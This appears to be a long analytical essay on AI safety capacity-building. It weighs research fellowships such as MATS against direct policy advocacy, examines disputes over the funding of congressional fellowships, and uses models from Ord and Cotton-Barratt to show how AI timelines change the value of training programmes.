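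The real field is probably closer to the first row, though the evidence is thin. If 1,100 people work in AI safety and the field grows by 25% to 40% a year, it gains 275 to 440 posts a year, or one for every five to seven research fellows. Some fellows are students, and others will do a second fellowship before they look for a job. Still, mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 23 of the 56 MATS fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. Most programmes select less strictly than MATS, but if the proportion of their fellows who are that good is half as high, there are already about as many qualified candidates as new jobs.

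A field short of jobs needs people to manage researchers, raise money and handle administration, as well as founders. Without them, new research posts will not open. An organisation with money and good applicants but nobody to run its programmes may gain more from a competent manager than from another researcher. The opposite is true of a team with plenty of managers and no good research ideas. The same person could be worth far more in one job than in the other, so Bergal's general claim is less useful than knowing what a particular organisation is missing.

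Moving out of research also carries a personal risk. 80,000 Hours says people generally find it easier to move from direct work to capacity-building than to move back, and that the median technical job pays more. Someone who is unsure can begin part-time, as the Stanford students who started MATS did. A reader of Bergal's post suggested that her team could insure people it wanted to make the move, paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and could not find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person. The reader expected most people to find work within a few months, and three months at the highest rate would cost $15,000, less than half of what MATS spends on one additional fellow.

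## How does talent-building compare with direct policy work?

Researchers can usually publish a result whenever it is ready. But people who work on policy advise, draft texts and negotiate, and even a good draft is worth very little if it reaches a committee a month after the vote. Their influence also depends on rank. Victoria Houed, a technologist who spent a fellowship year in the office of the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that she had not expected leadership posts, committee seats and length of service to count for so much in Congress. "All these things matter more than whether or not you have good ideas," she said.

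The rewards of policy work are also more uneven than those of research. A law can bind every AI company in a state or country, but most bills fail. Suppose an advocate has a 1% chance of securing a law that would otherwise fail, and that the law is worth 500 years of research. Her expected contribution is worth five years of research, though she will most likely achieve nothing. Quality-adjusted research years leave out policy labour, so her contribution would be zero by that measure.

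Much of the comparison with talent-building depends on when the opening comes. Suppose an advocate who works on a bill this year raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points if the vote is this year. If she runs a fellowship instead, she adds four people to congressional offices, who start next year and each raise the chance by 1 point. Let *q* be the probability that the vote comes after they arrive. The fellowship does more when

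*4 × q > 2 × (1 − q)*

which means when *q* is above one third. If three of the four would have found such jobs anyway, *q* has to be above two thirds. This is a little harsh on the advocate, because it treats her work as worthless if the vote comes later.

### Four policy fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, two American non-profits, place technical experts in government offices and fund the placements. GovAI, a research organisation with programmes in London and Washington, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, run shorter fellowships that prepare people for policy careers.

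| Fellowship | Length | Where fellows work | Fellows | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1–2 years | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | More than 80 since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | Over 90% of alumni moved to full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress | 10 or 12 months | Congress | 140, with 16 in the 2026 class | Over two thirds stay in the public sector |
| GovAI | 3 months | GovAI, on supervised research | 74 in 2025 | Examples of where alumni went |

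Horizon recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, trains them and helps them find a host. A Horizon Institute for Public Service job notice lists pay of $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year. At those two rates, salaries for 35 fellows would total $2.7 million and $6.7 million a year. TechCongress recruits early-career and mid-career engineers, computer scientists and other technologists. Its fellows have three weeks of orientation and then interview with congressional offices, with equal numbers joining Democrats and Republicans (TechCongress, 2026).

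IAPS accepts fellows from a wide range of backgrounds. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a Marine Corps pilot and a professor who runs a public management course. One fellow in its *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists helping to draft EU codes of practice for frontier AI among his past work. If he later helps write a law, IAPS could claim only part of the credit.

Published outcomes are not comparable across programmes, and even TechCongress' own figures measure different things. Its *About Us* states that over two thirds of fellows stay in the public sector, but in Roll Call's article its founder, Travis Moore, gives two thirds as the combined share who move into public service and non-profits. By the strictest measure, 35 of just over 130 fellows, or about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship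 and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a figure of over 90%, but this covers any full-time role in policy or government. Horizon also chose fellows who already wanted such careers, so some would have had them without the fellowship.

TechCongress also publishes a list of what its fellows worked on. It credits them with helping to organise a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. These achievements are closer to what a funder wants to know than job titles are, but senators can hold hearings and pass laws without a fellow, and TechCongress does not estimate what would have happened without the fellows.

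Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that GovAI's summer fellowship gave her a better network and time to learn what people in the field were doing. She then became a grantmaker, so any effect her fellowship had on policy comes through the people she funds.

### Do private funders gain influence?

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. Politico investigated Horizon's use of the law in an October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

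Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of each fellow's backers.

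Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. It also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals, but several of Politico's experts disputed this. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

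The reply about screening is the least convincing. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. A funder can influence policy by helping people with a certain outlook into government, without giving them instructions. However, the host offices choose and supervise their fellows, and Politico did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor.

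Conservatives have since made a similar complaint for different reasons. The critics in Politico's reporting worried that fellows would distract Congress from the harm AI already does. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raises concerns about fellows who promote the effective altruism movement's aims, such as limits on chip exports to China. It reports nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so placing fellows with both parties hasn't ended the criticism. Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host organisations entirely direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism.

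Disclosure remains incomplete. The Examiner reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can keep the original donor's name out of public filings, so Skaggs could not learn from the filings who gave the money.

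TechCongress has stricter rules. It takes no money from companies, lets no funder provide more than 25% of its budget and gives funders no say in selection or placement. The Ford Foundation's *General support and core support for organizational strengthening* records a grant to TechCongress of $4.3 million over four years. If Ford pays it evenly, TechCongress needs a budget of at least $4.3 million a year to stay within the 25% limit. InfluenceWatch has still criticized TechCongress, pointing to its founder's past as a Democratic staffer and to early money from Reid Hoffman, a technology billionaire. By contrast, the American Association for the Advancement of Science let five AI companies supply about 35% of the funding for one of its fellowships, but said the companies had no influence over who took part or where the fellows worked.

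A programme's funding can also become a political risk for its fellows. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A fellow whose funder is out of favour may find it harder to get a government job, however good she is. Advocates who take the same money also run that risk, but they do not claim to be neutral.

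### Two bills

California's SB 53 is an example of direct advocacy over two years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill, used their report to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Encode, an advocacy group, co-sponsored both bills, which in California means it helped promote them from outside the legislature. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 while she was at high school, two years before Horizon began, so Encode did not grow out of Horizon's fellowship. Some people who later worked on the bill may still have come through a training programme.

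The link to a fellowship is clearer in Washington, but the result was worse. While Republican Senator Jim Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.

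The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no answer. It found two other fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls. One had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Both received offers to continue working in government. Horizon therefore supplied people who worked on export controls, but the fellow's presence in Banks's office does not show that the bill depended on her, because a senator who already wants to restrict chip exports has good reason to ask for a fellow who understands chips.

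### The case for policy first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, spent most of its history on technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and communication, because it thought research on aligning AI was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In autumn 2025 it hosted a launch event for a book by its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

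If MIRI is right that technical research won't produce a solution in time, training more technical researchers is no better than doing the research oneself. MIRI's argument gives much less reason to favour advocates over people who train advocates. Its own change of direction drew on earlier talent-building, since two MATS alumni, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, helped explore its new work on technical governance.

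A more direct reason to do policy work now is that opponents of stricter AI oversight are already trying to influence the 2026 congressional elections, and someone who enters a fellowship in 2027 will be too late to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), a political committee called Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million to elect candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Public First, a rival committee that wants stricter oversight, hoped to raise $50 million, of which Anthropic had pledged $20 million.

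### The case that staff are the limit

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes Congress as having more AI proposals than it can judge. Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, and one draft in Congress runs to nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Without experts of their own, staff often rely on briefings from companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and Google spent $16.5 million.

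Policy skills also take time to learn. In Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on science, says "We're always talent-blocked" and cites getting a provision into the annual defence bill as something people have to learn. Garg and Zwetsloot, who took part in the same conversation, both make their living from bringing people into this kind of work or funding it, but the GAIN AI Act suggests that Garg's example is a good one.

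It is less clear that policy is short of people who want to enter it. IAPS struggled to find staff for a fellowship with thousands of applicants, which suggests that there are plenty of beginners but too few people to train them. MATS had similar trouble finding mentors. It approached 25 governance and policy researchers before its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, and only seven expressed interest. Other fellowships had probably already taken many of the best mentors.

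Congress could also hire the experts itself. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a new one would cost closer to $100 million. At Horizon's $190,000 each, that would pay for more than 500 people. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a smaller team for the same purpose, and it has grown from 49 staff to over 100. The 50 or so posts it has added outnumber all the alumni TechCongress has moved into congressional staff jobs.

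Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says that Congress can create such bodies but doesn't seem to want to. If he is right, persuading Congress to create them would do more to end the shortage than another fellowship could, though the new posts would still need qualified applicants. The Siegel Family Endowment (2023), which funds TechCongress, calls fellowships a good way to seed expertise but an inefficient way to sustain it, and would prefer more fellows to become permanent staff.

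### What would settle it

Horizon places every fellow, but that is weak evidence of a shortage, because most offices would accept a free expert. What offices do when the free year ends is better evidence. If they regularly try to hire their fellow and cannot match her other offers, pay is the problem. If they advertise the job and nobody suitable applies, more training would help. If they have no budget for the post, somebody has to lobby for the money.

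The reasons bills fail would also help to distinguish the two cases. Drafting mistakes and unanswered technical questions would point to a lack of trained staff. California's governor vetoed SB-1047, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped the GAIN AI Act, so both are better evidence for advocacy. But this method overlooks bills that no one wrote because no one in the office understood the subject.

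Fellowships could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one. Congress has too few offices for this comparison to work by counting laws. Suppose 20% of offices without a fellow get a provision on AI into law within two years, and 30% of offices with one do. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 290 offices in each group, or 580 in total, but Congress has only 535 voting members. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as amendments or questions asked at hearings, and interview staff about who suggested each one. Former staff would probably be easier to interview than current staff, because they no longer have to let a senator take credit for writing the bill.

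## How does the time left change the choice?

Training takes time, so its value depends on how long graduates can work before the danger arrives. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines which kinds of work do more good early and which late.

### Ord's advice in 2014

Ord found one general reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict its form. Early researchers may therefore answer the wrong question, or one that later tools would have made easy.

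Ord's other considerations favour starting early. Course setting is worth more the sooner it happens, because a movement that trains specialists in the wrong risk wastes more effort each year it carries on. Early self-improvement also brings benefits for longer, as a degree does. Ord counted better time management, political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement, provided the gains need little upkeep.

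Growth is the timing consideration most relevant to talent-building. Invested money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and recruiting can increase the supply of labour faster than that until the people most likely to be interested have joined. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or fall apart.

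Serial depth means that some work has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and a long chain of research results may be similar. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years earlier.

He concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and more direct research in the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These figures were guesses. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility or help to attract people.

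The decade Ord was writing about ended in 2024. He also relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives his own median for transformative AI as 2038, only 12 years away. By his own reasoning, nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to put off direct work, and growth has less time to compound.

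### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing early

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gives another reason to do direct work soon. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on safety can do anything about it, whereas many more people will have had time to help if it arrives late. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the five decades after that.

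He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. An extra year of research then adds a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large. This gives

*value of work on early arrival / value of work on late arrival = P × N × R*

where *P* is the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival, *N* is how well today's work suits the early case compared with the late one, and *R* is the total work the late case will receive divided by the total for the early one. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so preparing for early arrival was about three times as valuable, although early arrival was much less likely.

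Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far therefore makes the total 1% higher at every later date. The ratio becomes *P × H*, where *H* is past work on late arrival divided by past work on early arrival. With a median *H* of 3, the ratio is 0.66, so preparing for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for early arrival. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

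The inputs are too uncertain to support either ratio. In the first model, the lowest estimate of every term gives a ratio of 0.12, and the highest gives 153. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a project to improve on such guesses, partly by checking how well people in the past predicted which precautions would help.

*P* has probably changed a lot since 2015. Ord's median of 2038 is three years after the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, so on Ord's view early and late arrival now look roughly equally likely. With *P* at 1 and the other medians unchanged, the two models give 15 and 3, and both results favour preparing for early arrival. The other terms will have changed too, but nobody seems to have published new estimates.

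Cotton-Barratt thought work on late arrival was useful mainly for attracting more people and attention. He suggested separate efforts, with direct research aimed at early arrival and recruitment aimed at late arrival.

He also expected a few plans to fail because something unforeseen would happen before they produced results. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues that funders should probably spend more now, unintentionally gives an example when it names the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The foundation collapsed in November 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, and any money it had been saving for later was lost.

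### The research discount rate

CAIS's models of training programmes use a research discount rate of 20%, so research loses a fifth of its value for each year it is delayed. Research that starts eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of the same research today, so one research year today is worth about six then. For someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year, one research year today is worth only 0.23 research years eight years from now.

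CAIS expects an undergraduate partway through a degree to take roughly eight years to finish a doctorate. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of a student's future research relative to a professional's present research.

CAIS based its 20% on how new subjects grow. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* suggests that if one branch of interpretability had begun a year earlier, it would now have 20% more researchers. This is an argument about growth in Ord's sense, and it applies better to someone who starts a new subject than to the three-hundredth person working on it. CAIS acknowledged that others expect the best safety research to need more advanced models and better concepts, which would make later research more valuable. Ord's tenfold difference, spread over 25 to 35 years, means that the value of research rises by about 7% to 10%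 a year.

The discount rate affects student programmes most because their participants start research later. CAIS's models adjust for discounting, lower productivity early in a career, and people leaving AI. Together, these adjustments reduce the estimates for the summer course and the undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50, and the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, which takes secondary-school students, by a factor of 70. The estimate for the university student group falls by a factor of only about 20, since some members are already doing doctorates.

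At 20%, the NeurIPS workshop for professionals produces about ten times as much per dollar as the stipends. Assuming the students' careers follow the same course as the professionals' but eight years later, the stipends would overtake the workshop if research gained a little over 6% in value each year. Ord's figures imply a large enough gain for that, but not the gain of about 40% a year that the stipends would need to overtake the cheap NeurIPS social.

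The order of the programmes also changes with the discount rate in CAIS's full models. The undergraduate stipends become the best programme at very low rates. Among the student programmes, the student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

### How soon experts expect transformative AI

Timelines are estimates of the time left until AI has transformative effects. Ord collected several in March 2026, and they differ partly because the forecasters were predicting different events.

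| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | 2045 |

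The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

People at AI companies tend to expect automated research sooner. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen without any human involvement by the end of that year. Lermen advises readers to keep in mind that such statements come from commercial companies. Automated research might arrive some years before AI transforms the rest of the world.

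### How long a programme takes to pay back

A simple calculation shows how much these dates matter. Suppose research helps only until a fixed end date, perhaps because AI systems take over the research or because the outcome is settled by then. A programme produces

*research years gained = participants × effect × quality × (years left − lag)*

The gain from a recruitment program depends on how much it raises each participant's chance of joining the field, how good the recruits are compared with existing researchers, and how long they take to become useful. If they take longer than the time left, the gain is zero.

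A fellowship with 100 places and an effect of 7 percentage points would add seven full-time researchers once the lag is over, if the recruits are as good as existing researchers. An effect of that size is about as large as the NIH effect and within the range Arb Research gave for AI Safety Camp.

At MATS's cost of $40,800 for each additional fellow, the 100 places cost $4.08 million, which would pay for 8.2 years of a research scientist's work at CAIS's price of $500,000 a year. Mentors who give each fellow two hours a week for ten weeks lose another research year in total. The fellowship therefore has to produce more than 9.2 research years to beat spending the same money and time on research now.

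| Lag | 2 years left | 5 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.5 | 31.5 | 101.5 |
| 1 year | 7 | 28 | 98 |
| 3 years | 0 | 14 | 84 |
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 49 |

With seven recruits, the fellowship breaks even about 1.3 years after they become useful. If only two years are left, it therefore has to make them useful within about eight months. If 15 years are left, even a course for undergraduates who still need a doctorate more than breaks even. Halving the fellowship's effect or the recruits' quality doubles the break-even time from 1.3 years to 2.6.

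The 20% discount rate makes slow programmes look much worse. With 15 years left and a lag of eight years, the discounted gain is about 4 research years, less than half of what the programme uses. With five years left and a lag of three, the gain is about 6. CAIS derived the rate from the growth of research subjects, not from an end date, so it is reasonable to apply both the rate and an end date.

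Nobody knows how many years are left, so a funder should average over the possibilities. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that time runs out during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one and 37% later. The next table uses roughly 2, 5 and 15 years for these periods and shows the expected gain divided by the expected value of spending the money and time on research now. The last column adds Cotton-Barratt's assumption that research is worth more when less of it gets done in total. With the field's yearly output held constant, a research year counts 7.5 times as much if two years are left as if 15 are.

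| Lag | Fellowship compared with research now | The same, with extra weight on early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 year | 5.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 3.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 years | 2.0 times | 0.6 times |

A funder who planned only for the middle case, five years, would reject all training with an eight-year lag. Averaged over the possible end dates, such training produces twice as much as research now, despite a 63% chance of producing nothing. But if research before an early arrival counts for more, as Cotton-Barratt argues, the training produces less than research now. Fellowships with a lag of a year or less produce more than research now either way. This conclusion depends much more on the assumed effect than on the end date. With an effect of 2 points instead of 7, a fellowship with a one-year lag would produce only about 0.7 times as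 much as research now in the last column.

The calculation leaves out fellows who would have joined the field anyway but start sooner because of the programme. If 60 of the 100 start three months earlier, that adds 15 research years, more than the whole programme uses. This gain is about the same whether five years are left or fifteen, so speeding up people who are nearly ready should be a higher priority when less time is left. Catherine Brewer, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who went through GovAI's fellowship, guessed that friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier than she otherwise would have.

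The end date applies mostly to AI risk. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that the risk from asteroids is roughly the same at all times, while climate change is likely to do most of its damage in the long term. When someone trains researchers in those subjects, an eight-year lag means each recruit works fewer years, but it seldom makes the training useless.

### Are newcomers already too late?

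In 2026, commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagreed about how the time left changes the choice. One expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and thought that perhaps half of the people who start serious AI safety work in the next year would never match the best AI systems at research. This commenter would already give lower priority to the early stages of training people.

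Another reader replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand what is at stake and building tools that help companies or countries coordinate. The first reader agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but a newcomer who can't contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators. The second reader's reply supports policy training more than fellowships in general, since most fellows are in research programmes.

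How quickly newcomers become useful is a more direct test. One commenter who defended capacity-building said they had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another said the same of some secondary-school students. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, which led to an internship there.

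These are success stories, though, and the time depends on where one starts counting. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research soon after his MATS fellowship in 2023, but someone had given him a book on AI risk in 2015, and he spent the years between studying, partly to prepare for safety work. A fellowship for people like him takes months to produce results, whereas the book that set him on that path came seven years before he began safety research. This supports the sceptic's advice to put less into the early stages, but leaves the case for later ones largely intact.

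If half of the recruits never contribute, as the sceptic suggests, the fellowship in the first table adds 3.5 researchers instead of 7. With five years left and a lag of one year, it still produces 14 research years and uses 9.2. Whether the end date is 2028 is harder to settle. Experiments with AI agents suggest that they can already do much of the engineering but are worse at judging which questions matter, so people may remain useful for longer in some roles than in others. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times as fast before safety research does, which would leave safety more dependent on people. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly.

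The reader who expected AI safety to receive much more money soon also wanted capacity-building to start as early as possible. Programmes take time to set up, so if this work starts only when the money arrives, the money will be spent badly at first. This is a good reason to train people now if the money comes well before the end date, but if the money and the end date both come in 2028, most of the money will also be too late.

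### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people to stop choosing between short and long timelines. He thinks the disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for each of them to be unsure, and notes that most already are. A government that waits for certainty will probably get it too late to do anything useful.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AI might come too soon. Ryan Kidd, who went on to run MATS, later told Bergal that the book had convinced him to work on AI risk straight away. He ranked it second among the influences on his career.

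Ord also expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which makes direct work now more valuable. This sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after considering them. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

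Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for AI arriving soon, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, such as earning doctorates, starting new research fields and training students. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that too few people would prepare for early arrival, because they would look foolish if it didn't happen.

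Different people can prepare for different dates. A researcher who can already run good experiments can work on the systems of the next two years, while a student group recruits people for the 2030s. The group should be careful about what it teaches because, as Ord points out, by 2035 there may be different leading companies, different core technologies and a president nobody now expects. Lessons on testing one company's current model will be out of date well before then, but experimental design and statistics will probably still be useful.

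## Can more researchers or more research make the risk worse?

Estimates of what training achieves usually count a recruit who never contributes as zero, but a recruit who speeds up AI development would have a negative effect. An appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists other ways to do harm, such as misrepresenting the main ideas to a wide audience or giving influence to people who make the field worse. Bergal cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of serious harm. Her best guess is still that work on global catastrophic risks has done much more good than harm.

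80,000 Hours has seen talent-building backfire but thinks this is much rarer than success, because people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them and seldom give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Even if backfiring is rare, a few very harmful careers could outweigh many useful ones.

### Graduates who go into AI development

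In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS also gave a figure of 3.7% that year. A reader of Bergal's post compared the 1.4% with the 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and concluded that only about three alumni go into capabilities for every 100 who go into safety. MATS replied that its career records show one alum in a capabilities job for every eight in safety jobs, or about 12 for every 100 in safety.

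Surveys probably undercount alumni who have moved to capabilities work, because they have less reason to answer a safety programme's questions. If 10% of the 54% who did not respond in 2024 worked on capabilities, then about 6% of all alumni did.

Someone outside MATS looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, and estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced AI) but not on an explicit safety team. The estimate was quick and relied on AI tools and subjective judgement, but it did not depend on alumni answering a survey.

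The share who work at frontier laboratories in any role could be much larger. The average in MATS's 2025 survey was 81%, with a range of 50% to 100% across nine cohorts, but that average cannot be typical of all alumni if most of them do safety work. By early 2026, 446 people had been through MATS, and 81% of them would be 361, almost as many as the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found at four large AI companies.

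A job at an AI lab can be safety work. Some experiments require access to a company's newest models. A Google DeepMind employee also argued, in a discussion of MATS's results, that whoever builds human-level AI should have an excellent alignment team. The employee admitted to being biased and agreed that sending people to capabilities teams would be bad.

But a safety team can also help its employer move faster. One commenter on Bergal's post worried about methods that keep today's models under control but would fail on much more capable ones. If a company always releases systems slightly more powerful than its methods can handle, better methods only let it release more powerful systems. So a graduate's job title matters less than whether her team can delay a release and whether its methods will still work on later models. None of the alumni surveys covered either question.

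Kidd's main reply, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), is that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, partly to put off people who just wanted a job in AI. This is a good reason to think MATS creates few new AI developers. It is less reassuring about fellows who would have become developers anyway, because the fellowship may have made them more skilled.

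A reader of Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if these companies are counted among the results, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* also called the people who started these companies the central examples of AI safety founders, but had some doubt about DeepMind.

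Another reader replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it led to, including a public record of taking the danger seriously for years. This reader still thought it was plausible that the total effect was negative. Another reply was that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that new recruits will speed it up much less than the early ones did. This reply is more useful for deciding what to do today, because it does not require knowing how history would have gone without the movement.

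### Does growth lower the quality of researchers?

In the comments on his post about founders, Kidd claimed that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. The critic thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Kidd said this did not match his experience, and cited an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% to 4.3% in three years, along with rising mentor ratings, coding-test scores and job placements.

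These figures are inconclusive. The acceptance rate falls whenever more people apply, and the critic pointed out that this would happen if AI safety had begun to attract people who mainly want status and pay. Higher coding scores are weak evidence of better research, since they barely predict mentors' ratings. The ratings may have risen because MATS added mentors who are easier to satisfy. The critic suspected that newer mentors mostly want machine-learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically correct and considered it "a feature, not a bug".

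Both may well be right. Fellows could have become better at running experiments while thinking less about which experiments would reduce the risk.

Independent evidence is scarce. In the 2025 survey, about 85% of respondents from the three oldest cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 36% of those from the two newest. The newest fellows had hardly had time to publish, so the gap isn't evidence about their ability. One mentor at a recent poster session thought a large majority of the projects were shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, arguing that three months of careful thought helps a fellow's career less than a project with a visible result. The mentor had chosen the next group of fellows partly for their willingness to sit and think.

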